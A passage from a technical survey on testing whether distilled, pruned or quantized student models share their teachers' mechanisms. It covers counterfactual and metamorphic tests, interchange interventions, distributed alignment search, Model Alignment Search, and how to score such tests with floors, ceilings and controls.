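A student may fail a counterfactual test because of distillation, or because any small model trained on the same data would fail. Separating these explanations requires a control model of the same size trained without a teacher. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) included such controls in an early study of two similar students, DistilBERT and MiniLM.

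Abbasi (2026) used the same kind of control in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, planting a shortcut in real data. The classifiers identify which of 102 web services produced an encrypted internet connection from features such as the size and timing of its packets. Abbasi numbered the services and gave each connection an extra feature with eight possible values. With probability $\rho$ the value was the remainder when the service's number is divided by 8, and otherwise it was random. When the value is the remainder, it narrows the choice from 102 services to 12 or 13.

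To measure how much each model relied on the feature, Abbasi scored the model once with the feature's correct value and once with a wrong one. The score was macro-F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases and weights every service equally. The table shows how much the score fell with the wrong value. The teacher had 2.3 million parameters and the students 101,000.

| Reliability of the shortcut in training | Teacher | Student trained without a teacher | Distilled student |
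|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| 90% | 0.103 | 0.185 | 0.196 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 0.945 | 0.870 |

At 50% and 90% reliability, the distilled student depended on the shortcut nearly twice as much as its teacher did. The control student, trained without a teacher, depended on it about as much as the distilled student at those levels and more at 100%, so the gap doesn't appear to be a failure of distillation. Abbasi attributes the gap to model size. The figures fit that explanation, but the shortcut experiment compared only two model sizes on one week of traffic.

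A teacher's reliance on a feature can affect even a student that does not use the feature. In another condition, the student never saw the planted feature but learned from a teacher that relied on it. The student's macro-F1 was unchanged, but it became more overconfident. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.0086 higher than that of students whose teachers had learned without the feature. Flipping the feature could not have revealed this effect, because the student did not receive the feature as an input.

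### Edits to natural data

Ordinary photographs and texts don't come with a list of latents or a function that generates the data from them, so an experimenter cannot change the sentiment of a review while holding everything else fixed.

Heatmaps estimate how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction, without requiring edits to the image. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* used them on students whose training images contained planted handwritten digits. When the digits perfectly predicted the class, heatmaps for students from two of the three distillation methods, including the one that used outputs alone, mainly highlighted the top-left corner of the image instead of the bird. In the worst case, the student's heatmaps correlated negatively with the teacher's. However, heatmaps do not directly measure how the prediction would change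 if a region were altered.

The alternative is to edit real examples and judge whether the right answer changes. A contrast set contains small edits that change the right answer, such as replacing "not" with "very" in "The film was not good". A model that gives the same answer to both versions is not using a word that matters.

Software can search for such edits. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) looks for edits that move a model to its second most likely answer. It scores them by how often they succeed, how many words they insert, delete or replace, and how fluent the result is. But if the search runs only on the teacher, the edits it finds are already known to change the teacher's answer, so the student will tend to look less responsive. A fairer test set contains edits chosen without running either model, or an equal number found on each.

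Metamorphic testing uses edits that should not change the answer. It began as a way to test software when the correct output is unknown. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check that a program returns the same value for $\pi - 1.234$. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to 677 school mathematics problems. It changes the characters' names in 341 of them and the format of the numbers in 336, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". These counts exclude pairs that the edit made ambiguous. It counts a flip when a model solves the original problem but fails on the edited one.

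A model that gives the same answer to every input passes every metamorphic test, and on a yes-or-no task, a model that reverses its answer after any edit can do well on a contrast set. A good test therefore includes both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not.

Comparing a student with its teacher also requires a different standard from testing robustness. If changing a name misleads the teacher, it should mislead a faithful student too. *Fragile Reasoning* counts only changes from right to wrong answers, so its count would miss cases where an edit corrects one model's answer but not the other's.

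### Renamed programs

Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, ran a metamorphic test on teachers and students that classify program code. The teachers were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each about 499 megabytes. The distillation method AVATAR had compressed each into a 3-megabyte student. In one task, the models decided whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), and in the other, whether a function has a security flaw.

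Panichella asked ChatGPT to rename functions and their inputs with synonyms or expanded abbreviations, for example changing "args" to "arguments". Random strings would have been easier to generate, but programmers do not write that way. A parser checked that the new code was grammatical, and Panichella inspected a sample by hand to confirm that its behaviour was the same. Every program had one renamed version, and both models received the same one. The score was the number of prediction flips:

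$$\text{flips} = \big|\{\,t : M(t) \neq M(t')\,\}\big|$$

where $M$ is the model, $t$ the original code and $t'$ the renamed version.

| Task and model | Test examples | Teacher's flips | Student's flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 4,000 | 32 (0.8%) | 172 (4.3%) |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 4,000 | 45 (1.1%) | 115 (2.9%) |
| Security flaws, CodeBERT | 2,732 | 406 (14.9%) | 449 (16.4%) |
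| Security flaws, GraphCodeBERT | 2,732 | 399 (14.6%) | 438 (16.0%) |

The CodeBERT student flipped more than five times as often as its teacher on clone detection. When Panichella repeated AVATAR's procedure many times, the number of flips varied widely between runs. The median was lower, at 129.5, but still four times the teacher's count.

On security flaws, the CodeBERT teacher flipped on 406 programs and the student on 449. These similar totals do not show that the models respond alike. If the student flipped on all of the teacher's 406, the two reacted differently to only 43 programs, or 1.6%. If they flipped on entirely different programs, they reacted differently to 855, or 31%. Measuring interventional fidelity therefore requires comparing the two models' responses program by program.

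Panichella then included renamed code in distillation, which reduced the number of flips. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also trains students on edited inputs.

### MetaCompress

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code*, studied the same two teachers and tasks, with students from three distillation methods. Their framework, MetaCompress, borrows the idea of a relation that must hold between outputs but does not edit the inputs. Wang describes its findings as behaviour under transformed programs. In fact, teacher and student receive the same original program, and MetaCompress checks four relations between their outputs:

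- The student gives the same answer as the teacher.
- The KL divergence from teacher to student is at most 0.5.
- If the teacher's confidence is at least 0.9, the student gives the same answer with a confidence of at least 0.9.
- Teacher and student have similar accuracy within each group of inputs, when grouped by the teacher's confidence.

For the first three, the score is the share of inputs that violate the relation. For the last, it is the average accuracy gap between the two models across the groups.

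| Relation | Clone detection | Security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 3–7% | 29–36% |
| KL divergence at most 0.5 | 3–19% | 0–31% |
| Confident answers preserved | 3–4% | 43–62% |
| Accuracy gap by confidence group | 0.2–6.3 points | 1.6–14.3 points |

The often-quoted figure of 62% is the worst single case, the GraphCodeBERT student made by AVATAR on the security task. It includes cases where the student gave the same answer as its teacher but with less confidence. In an example from Awal and colleagues, the teacher assigns a probability of 0.99 to a flaw and another student assigns 0.51, which counts as a violation although both are right. CodeBERT has no score for this relation on the security task because its teacher was never confident enough.

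The simpler result, that teacher and student often disagree, is harder to dismiss. On the security task, they gave different answers to around a third of the programs, even though their accuracies were within about three percentage points. The teachers were right only about 61% of the time. If the GraphCodeBERT teacher and its AVATAR student had made independent errors, they would have disagreed on 48% of programs, but they disagreed on 36%. The student had therefore learned some of its teacher's behaviour, but far less than their similar accuracies suggest.

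A student can also satisfy one relation and violate another. AVATAR's CodeBERT student disagreed with its teacher on 29% of the security programs, but their KL divergence exceeded 0.5 on 0% of them. This can happen when both models' probabilities are close to 0.5. If one model gives "flaw" a probability of 0.55 and the other gives it 0.45, their answers differ but the divergence is only about 0.02.

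All four relations measure output fidelity on ordinary inputs. In a separate experiment, Awal and colleagues edited programs using three adversarial attacks. Each attack renames variables and queries the model repeatedly to find names that make it change a correct answer. On clone detection with CodeBERT, one attack succeeded on 16.9% of programs against the teacher and 48.6% against the AVATAR student. Wang's figure of a "285% greater" drop comes from this result, but the student's rate is just under three times the teacher's, so it is less than 200% greater.

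Teacher and student were much closer in other cases. On the security task with GraphCodeBERT, the same attack succeeded 79.6% of the time against the teacher and 79.5% against the AVATAR student, and in a few clone detection settings the student was harder to fool than the teacher. The attacks tailor the new names to the model under attack, so teacher and student did not face the same edited programs, and the results measure how easily each model can be fooled. Panichella's fixed set of renamed programs is a better test of whether two models respond the same way to the same change.

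### Tests of other compressed models

Compression can make a model less sensitive to edits. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) attacked the prompts of code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The quantized version was more resilient in 51.59% of the experiments and the full-precision version in 42.86%. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) also found that quantization made language models more robust to character and word changes that preserve meaning. This robustness is good for users, but a compressed model that resists edits that mislead the original still responds differently from it.

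Tests with edits that should change the answer are much rarer for compressed language models. The closest recent work concerns recourse, the change that would get someone a different decision. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and the applicant learns that a slightly higher income would reverse the decision. After quantization, the model might refuse both the original application and the one with the higher income. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) argues that pruning and distillation can likewise preserve accuracy without preserving this counterfactual behaviour, and proposes training quantized models to keep recourse valid. For models that write out their reasoning, *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) edits an earlier passage and measures how strongly the teacher and its students still prefer their original choice.

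Researchers have not agreed on how to score such tests, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of 45 papers, lists the lack of standard metrics and the narrow coverage of tasks and programming languages among the field's gaps.

### Same features, different steps

A student that matches its teacher on a counterfactual test set may still respond differently to features that the test set doesn't change. Testing more features reduces this risk, and in synthetic data such as the dominoes, the tests can cover every planted cue.

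Even a complete list of the features each model uses would not show that the two models work the same way inside. The three adders, for instance, would pass any test that changed only their inputs. Two dominoes classifiers might also both rely on the clothing picture alone, but one might identify the item as a sandal and then look up the matching class, while the other maps fragments of the outline directly to the class. Removing the photograph or the box would affect neither, and changing the clothing would affect both equally.

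Cindy Wu and colleagues define mechanisms only in terms of inputs and outputs, so these two classifiers count as using the same mechanism. They chose this restriction deliberately, and suggest that later work look for the circuits that process each feature. To tell the classifiers apart, an experimenter has to intervene partway through the computation, for example by swapping internal activations between inputs.

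## Interchange interventions on teacher and student

An interchange intervention test runs the teacher and the student on the same two inputs and makes matching changes inside both. It has five steps:

1. Choose a site in the student and a site in the teacher that should correspond to it.
2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source.
3. Run both models on the source input and record the activation at each site.
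4. Run both models on the base input, replacing the activation at each site with the one that the same model had on the source input.
5. Compare the two outputs.

The experimenter repeats this for many pairs of inputs. No activation passes from one model to the other. The two sites can therefore differ in size, and the models can encode the same information in different ways. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the test measures ordinary output agreement.

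### The operation in symbols

Wu and colleagues write the swap with the two operations described earlier, reading activations and fixing them. For a model $M$ and a group of its neurons $N$, $\mathrm{GetVals}(M, x, N)$ gives the activations of $N$ on the input $x$, and $\mathrm{SetVals}(M, N, v)$ gives the model with $N$ fixed at the values $v$. For a source input $s$, a base input $b$ and output neurons $N^y$, the interchange intervention is

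$$\mathrm{IntInv}(M, N, s, b) = \mathrm{GetVals}\big(\mathrm{SetVals}(M, N, \mathrm{GetVals}(M, s, N)),\; b,\; N^y\big)$$

An alignment $\Pi$ assigns a teacher site $\Pi(N_S)$ to each student site $N_S$. The test then compares

$$\mathrm{IntInv}(S, N_S, s, b) \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{IntInv}(T, \Pi(N_S), s, b)$$

The teacher's output after the swap is the expected answer for the student. In most other research that uses swaps, the expected answer comes from an algorithm that a person wrote, such as "add $a$ and $b$, then add $c$". Someone has to guess that algorithm, which is difficult for most of what a language model does. Comparing two models doesn't require a guess because researchers can make the swap in the teacher too.

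A match can show that two sites play the same role, but not what that role is. A match is also weak evidence when the swap leaves the teacher's output unchanged, because a student site with no effect on the student's output would match too.

### Corresponding interventions and effects

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the condition with two maps. The state map $\tau$ translates the values of all the detailed model's parts into values for the simple model's parts. The intervention map $\omega$ translates an intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one.

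Wu and colleagues treat the student as the simple model and the teacher as the detailed one. The condition then becomes

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(T_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(S_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate. $T_i$ is the teacher under intervention $i$, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all of a model's parts after it has processed its input. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the teacher, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the intervention first and then runs the student. Both routes must give the same values.

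Suppose the teacher in the earlier adder example stores $a+b$, while the student stores ten times that sum and divides by ten before adding $c$. The state map multiplies the teacher's stored value by ten, and the intervention map turns "set the stored value to 4" into "set the stored value to 40". The condition holds even though the two stored values differ whenever $a+b$ is nonzero.

No such map exists for the student that stores $b+c$. On the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), the teacher stores 3 both times, but this student stores 5 and then 4. A state map would have to translate 3 into two different values. Geiger and colleagues point out that the abstraction fails for that alignment whenever this happens.

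The full condition covers every aligned part of the two models and every intervention that $\omega$ can translate. Practical tests are weaker. They usually compare only the outputs on a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### An example with years

"The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" is a greater-than prompt, because a sensible continuation is a two-digit number greater than 32. It can serve as the base. The source can be the same prompt with the starting year changed to 1789, so that the continuation should be greater than 89.

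Suppose a site in the teacher's middle layers holds the year given in the sentence, and later layers turn that year into a range of possible answers. After the swap, the site holds 89, so the teacher should favour 90 to 99 even though the base prompt still contains 1732.

A student with the teacher's mechanism should change in the same way. If the student's paired site holds nothing about the year, the student should keep favouring 33 to 99. But a student whose site already holds the finished range of answers would also switch to 90 to 99, because that is the source's answer. This pair of inputs therefore cannot distinguish a site that holds the year from one that holds the answer.

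A different source can, such as "The war that ended in the year 1789 began in the year 17", for which sensible answers are below 89. The table shows the years each model should favour with this source.

| Model | No swap | Source: war began in 1789 | Source: war ended in 1789 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, site holds the year | 33–99 | 90–99 | 90–99 |
| Student, site holds the year | 33–99 | 90–99 | 90–99 |
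| Student, site holds nothing about the year | 33–99 | 33–99 | 33–99 |
| Student, site holds the finished answer | 33–99 | 90–99 | 00–88 |

With the second source, the swap gives the teacher only the number 89, and the teacher still outputs a later year because the base sentence requires one. The swap gives the student that stores finished answers "below 89", so it outputs a year below 89. Without a swap, all four models give the same answers.

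These are idealised outputs. Real models spread their probability over many years, and a swap may shift only part of it. A student that still favours 33 to 99 after the swap may have the teacher's mechanism at a different site, for instance if it uses the year one layer earlier than the experimenter assumed. The test's result therefore depends on which sites the experimenter pairs.

### Choosing which sites to compare

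The simplest alignment pairs layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of the student with the middle of the teacher. Wu and colleagues defined three versions for students of BERT. The first pairs every student layer with a block of consecutive teacher layers, so each layer of a 3-layer student is paired with four layers of a 12-layer teacher. The second pairs only the middle layers, and the third pairs two student layers with the teacher's final two.

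Wu and colleagues used these alignments to train students, and training can make a chosen alignment correct, but an alignment chosen for an already trained student may be wrong. Matching layers by relative depth assumes that the student divides the computation among its layers in the same proportions as the teacher. A shallower student might instead compress the early steps into a single layer and use the rest for later steps.

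When a student starts from layers copied from its teacher, we can guess more specifically which layers correspond. DistilBERT's layer 3 began as a copy of its teacher's layer 7 (counting from 0), so it is natural to pair them. Distillation then changed the student's weights, so even this pair needs testing.

An experimenter can also try every pair of student and teacher layers, or every pair of attention heads. A 6-layer student and a 12-layer teacher have 72 pairs of layers. If each layer has 12 heads, there are 10,368 pairs of heads, from 72 in the student and 144 in the teacher. With so many candidates, some will match well by chance, so the experimenter should select pairs on one set of inputs and report results on another.

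Ablation can narrow the search for matching heads. The experimenter removes each head in turn, measures how much the model's performance falls, and pairs teacher and student heads whose removal has similar effects. If removing one teacher head lowers accuracy on the year prompts by 30 points and removing one student head lowers it by 28, the two are candidates. They may still have different functions, since a head that finds the year and a head that compares years can be equally important. Heads can also compensate for each other, so that either one can be removed without lowering performance. Measuring the effects on several tasks makes a coincidental match less likely, and a swap can then test whether the paired heads carry the same information.

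Another approach pairs sites with similar activations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs, then checks whether the same pairs are similar in both models. This works even when the layers have different widths. However, it counts all activity at a site, including activity that doesn't affect the output, such as Braun and colleagues' elephants.

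Pruned models often need no search. If pruning removes whole units and keeps the others in place, each remaining student unit corresponds to the teacher unit it came from. Let $P$ be the matrix that selects the kept units from a teacher activation $h_T$, so that the matching student activation is $P h_T$. The corresponding swap in the teacher is

$$h_T' = h_T^{\text{base}} + P^\top P\,\big(h_T^{\text{source}} - h_T^{\text{base}}\big)$$

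In the teacher, the units that the student retains take their source values, and the rest stay at their base values. This can bias the comparison against the student if the removed units also carried information about the year, because the teacher then receives a mixture of 32 and 89 while the student receives only 89. Swapping the teacher's whole layer avoids the mixture, but transfers information that the student has no units to hold. A quantized model retains every unit, so each one corresponds to its original.

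### Distributed alignment search

Pairing individual units can fail when a network spreads one quantity over several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden units. The network decides whether two statements, $p$ and $q$, are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its hidden units are

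$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both statements are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

This network can also be treated as a student whose teacher keeps $p$ in one unit and $q$ in the other. In the base input only $q$ is true, and in the source both are. Replacing the teacher's first unit with its value from the source makes $p$ true, so the teacher outputs "true". The same swap in the student changes $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, and the student outputs "false".

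The student encodes the same two values as the teacher, but on axes rotated by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the student's activations back, swaps the first coordinate and then restores the rotation, the student also outputs "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation like this one. It replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^\top\big[(I - D)\,R\,h_b + D\,R\,h_s\big]$$

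where $h_s$ is the source activation, $R$ is the rotation, and $D$ selects the rotated coordinates to swap. Both the network and the algorithm it is compared with stay fixed. Gradient descent changes only $R$, so that the output after each swap moves closer to the expected answer.

Geiger and colleagues took their expected answers from hand-written algorithms. In one task, a network received two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the objects matched within both pairs or within neither. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) count as true, but (A, B, C, C) counts as false. The algorithm under test compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. For the network's first layer, DAS found rotations with an IIA of up to 1.00. A brute-force search over groups of unrotated neurons reached 0.60, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 0.73. Each score is the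 best of three runs, measured on the data DAS used for learning, so the scores may overstate how well the alignments would work on new inputs.

Another experiment applied DAS to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for an algorithm that stores whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentence contains a negation. But the part of the activation that seemed to store the relation between the words could be split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network had apparently stored the two words there and not yet computed their relation. An algorithm can therefore reach a perfect IIA even if it wrongly describes what the network stores at a site.

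An experimenter can also use DAS to compare a student with its teacher, taking the teacher's output after each swap as the expected answer. The experimenter still has to choose the layers and the number of coordinates to swap.

### Model Alignment Search

Matched swaps require two sites to play the same role, but allow their activations to encode information in unrelated ways. A stricter test moves activations directly from one network into the other. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, does this in both directions, after learning a rotation and a scale for each network. To move information from a teacher into a student, the method computes

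$$h_S' = Q_S^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_S\,h_S^{\text{base}} + D\,Q_T\,h_T^{\text{source}}\big]$$

$Q_T$ and $Q_S$ put the information that affects behaviour into the same coordinates in both networks. $D$ selects those coordinates, and the student keeps its own values for the rest. If the networks differ in width, the method adds zeros or drops coordinates as needed.

During training, the method moves activations from teacher to student, from student to teacher, and between inputs within each network. The swaps within a network help keep irrelevant activity out of the shared coordinates. If the method moves all behaviourally relevant information, the receiving network should behave as the source network did. Grant reports the accuracy for the worst-performing direction, so a mapping that works only one way gets a low score.

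Most of Grant's experiments used small networks trained to count. Each network saw 1 to 20 objects, one at a time, and then had to produce the same number of responses. Two recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one token to the next, could exchange activations successfully even though they started from different random weights. RSA gave a low similarity for their input layers, partly because of the kind of correlation it used.

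The opposite happened when Grant compared a recurrent network with a two-layer transformer. Their hidden states looked fairly similar by RSA and another correlation-based measure, but swaps between them worked poorly. This is because, as earlier research had found, the recurrent network carries a count forward, while the transformer recomputes the number at each step. Replacing one of the transformer's hidden states therefore does not change its count as it would in the recurrent network. An experimenter who paired sites only by similar activations could have missed this difference.

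How the networks coded numbers also depended on the task. Grant trained some recurrent networks to give the remainder after dividing the count by 4, and others to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS could locate a number in each network, but exchanging numbers between networks trained on different tasks worked less well.

Grant also compared the method with model stitching, which learns a map from one network's activations to another's and replaces the receiving activation entirely. Stitching worked almost perfectly even when the map had only two dimensions, whereas Model Alignment Search needed about four. Stitching is easier because it only has to find one activation that produces each required answer, and it can draw on information that the source network does not use. Successful stitching is therefore weaker evidence that two networks work alike.

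In a test on larger models, Grant fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, on either toxic or nontoxic text. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a nontoxic one. For nontoxic models, the type of partner made no significant difference. None of these experiments compared a student with its own teacher, so they show what the method can detect but not how similar distilled models usually are to their teachers.

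A student could pass matched swaps but fail Model Alignment Search. For example, it might store the year as a position on a curve, while the teacher stores it along a straight line. Each model would respond correctly to swaps of its own activations, but no rotation would turn one representation into the other. Passing Model Alignment Search is therefore better evidence than passing matched swaps that a tool built for the teacher's activations, such as a probe, can be adapted to the student by rotating and rescaling the activations.

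### Maps that do the computation themselves

A learned alignment can score well even when the models are not similar, if the map is powerful enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a neural network can match any algorithm for its task if the map can be any invertible function.

One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from its activation, calculate whatever value the algorithm needs and give that value its own coordinate. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the required answer, under the further assumption that such an activation exists for every possible answer. The map then performs the computation that the test was supposed to find in the network.

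Sutter and colleagues applied flexible maps to language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the other person's name. An untrained model cannot do this, but the maps reached an IIA of 100%. On the task with pairs of objects, the difference between layers found with DAS disappeared when flexible maps were used, so the results no longer showed where the network made its comparisons.

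Restricting the map to rotations makes it much harder to get a high IIA from an untrained network. When Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on untrained networks, it could not raise IIA above chance for small ones, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input, because a larger layer has more random structure for the search to use. Rotations can also miss real similarities, since some networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Sutter and colleagues conclude that no principled way exists to decide how flexible a map should be.

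Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but reply that a useful explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs, which a contrived map is unlikely to do. They cite Huang and collaborators, who used linear maps to locate the variables in a model's calculation and found that these helped predict its answers to altered versions of a task. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price in dollars falls between two limits might be given the same question in Turkish lira.

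For the year prompts, an experimenter could learn a map on sentences about wars in the 1700s and test it on sentences about voyages in the 1600s. A map that had only memorised the right response to each training swap should fail on the test sentences. Another useful control is to fit the same kind of map between the teacher and an untrained network of the student's size. If the untrained network scores 95% and the student scores 97%, the student's score is weak evidence about distillation.

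Sutter and colleagues also found that, as a language model was trained, simpler maps became enough to reach a perfect IIA. The complexity of the map can therefore indicate how closely a student resembles its teacher. A student that matches under a rotation resembles its teacher more closely than one that matches only through a large neural network. The objection does not apply to alignments fixed in advance, such as the kept units of a pruned model, because they have no adjustable map.

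### States that no input produces

A swap can put a model into a state that it would never reach in use. Suppose several attention heads encode the year 1732, and the experimenter replaces the activation of only one of them with its activation for 1789. The heads now encode different years, which may never happen on a real prompt. The teacher's output might match the year encoded by most of its heads, while the student's matches the year encoded by its strongest head. Their outputs would then differ after the swap even if they were the same on every possible prompt.

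The usual defence of interchange interventions is that they use only activations that real inputs produced. Geiger and colleagues emphasise this restriction, which avoids arbitrary replacements such as setting every unit to zero. The restriction applies to each swapped site separately, so the whole combination may still be unrealistic. With rotated coordinates, even the activation at a single site mixes base and source values and may match no input.

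Choosing the inputs and sites carefully reduces the problem. If the base and source differ only in the year, swapping every site that carries the year puts the model in nearly the same state as an ordinary prompt about 1789 would. An experimenter can also measure the distance from a swapped activation to the closest activation that a real input produces.

A variant of Model Alignment Search builds this into training. It finds a recorded activation in which the relevant quantities have the values expected after the swap, then adjusts the map to bring the swapped activation closer to it. Grant designed the variant for comparisons with brains, whose activity researchers can often record but not control. The same loss could also make swaps between language models more realistic. Grant cautions that Model Alignment Search is not guaranteed to remove all irrelevant activity.

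How serious this objection is depends on the purpose of the test. Disagreement in unreachable states matters little for predicting what a student will do on new prompts. But those states are relevant to finding out whether the student has the same backup heads as its teacher, or whether an edit to the teacher's activations will work on the student, because the edit itself may create such states.

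### More than one mechanism can fit

Even a single network may have more than one correct description. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

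The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to test every group of neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network with perfect IIA, each at several locations. They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. Many circuits did so perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

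A successful swap test therefore supports the claim that particular sites in the student and teacher have matching effects on the inputs tested, but it cannot establish that the two models share a single mechanism. They might match at the sites that one algorithm picks out and differ at those that another picks out.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response that requires only that an explanation predict a network's behaviour or help people control it. Several explanations can meet that standard at once. For researchers who want a unique explanation, they also consider stricter criteria and combinations of tests. Their networks were tiny, and nobody can check every group of neurons in a language model, so the number of competing explanations for a language model is unknown.

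When the experimenter compares the two models directly, they do not have to decide which algorithm the teacher follows, but they still have to choose which sites in the teacher and student to align. A student that fails under one alignment may pass under another, so a failure is evidence against a shared mechanism only to the extent that the experimenter has tried alternatives. A pass is more convincing if the same alignment also works on new kinds of input, and if a control network distilled from an unrelated teacher fails under an alignment chosen in the same way.

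## Scoring an intervention test

The most common score for an intervention test is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For $n$ matched swaps, it is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,y_S(b_j, s_j) = y_T(b_j, s_j)\,\big]$$

Here $y_T(b_j, s_j)$ is the teacher's top answer after the swap with base $b_j$ and source $s_j$, and $y_S$ is the student's. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

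IIA compares only the models' top answers. If a swap lowers the teacher's probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.55 and leaves the student's at 0.99, the answers still match. If it lowers the teacher's to 0.51 and the student's to 0.49, the answers differ, although the two models responded almost identically.

### The floor

Many swaps leave the teacher's answer unchanged, for instance because the base and the source have the same value at the site. Suppose this happens in 70% of swaps. A student that agrees with the teacher on every ordinary input, but whose own answer never changes under a swap, then has an IIA of 70%.

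Let $u$ be the share of swaps that leave the teacher's answer unchanged. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = u\,\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{unchanged}} + (1-u)\,\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{changed}}$$

With $u = 0.7$, a student that matches the teacher on all the unchanged swaps and half of the changed ones scores 85%, as does a student that matches on 85% of each. The first student misses half of the changes in the teacher's answers, while the second misses only 15% of them but sometimes changes its answer when the teacher does not. Reporting the match rates for changed and unchanged swaps separately distinguishes the two students.

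*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar split to test methods for locating facts inside one model. Suppose a method picks out part of an activation as the place where the model stores a city's continent. Replacing that part in a sentence about Paris with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo should change the model's continent for Paris to Asia, but the model should still answer that people in Paris speak French. The benchmark scores the two requirements separately and averages them. A method that picks a part with no effect on the model's answers gets 0 on the first and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5 however many pairs of each type the test contains.

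Another remedy is to use only pairs for which the answer should change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) does this for the carried digit in four-digit arithmetic. A swap succeeds only if the model gives the exact answer that the other carry would produce, so a model that ignores the swap scores zero. The swaps succeeded on 1.6% of held-out problems for one version of the model and 12.5% for another. However, a test that uses only such pairs cannot detect a student that changes its answer when it should not.

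### Controls and a ceiling

Controls can measure the floor directly. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on a task where it should say "yes" only if a price lies between two limits. They compared it with several algorithms, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. For an algorithm that checks the lower and upper limits separately, IIA was 0.83 at one site. When they replaced the learned rotation with a random one, IIA fell to 0.53.

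The floor differed between algorithms because the swaps changed the expected answer more often for some than for others. For two algorithms that fitted poorly, random rotations already gave about 0.60, and the best IIA for either was 0.72. The natural ceiling was Alpaca's accuracy on the task, 0.85, since the algorithms are always right. A rescaled score takes both into account:

$$\frac{\mathrm{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

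This gives 0.94 for the algorithm that checks both limits and about 0.48 for the better of the two poor ones. A score can exceed the ceiling because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake. An algorithm that checks only the lower limit reached an IIA of 0.90.

For a student, the ceiling is roughly its output fidelity. If it agrees with the teacher on 90% of ordinary inputs, an IIA much above 90% is unlikely. (For compressed models, a bound also links IIA to the distortion of their outputs, as the next section explains.)

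Two controls are useful when comparing a student with its teacher. A random-site control swaps a random group of student units the same size as the aligned site. A mismatched-alignment control keeps the student's site but pairs it with the wrong teacher site, such as layer 2 instead of layer 7. If either control scores nearly as high as the intended alignment, the alignment explains little of the result.

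Wu, Geiger and colleagues also used the untrained-network control described earlier. On a language model with random weights, their search reached IIAs of up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. The search had found directions that pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the price, and it could equally find directions that pushed it towards "dog" and "give". On new prompts, the IIA of these alignments fell to 0%.

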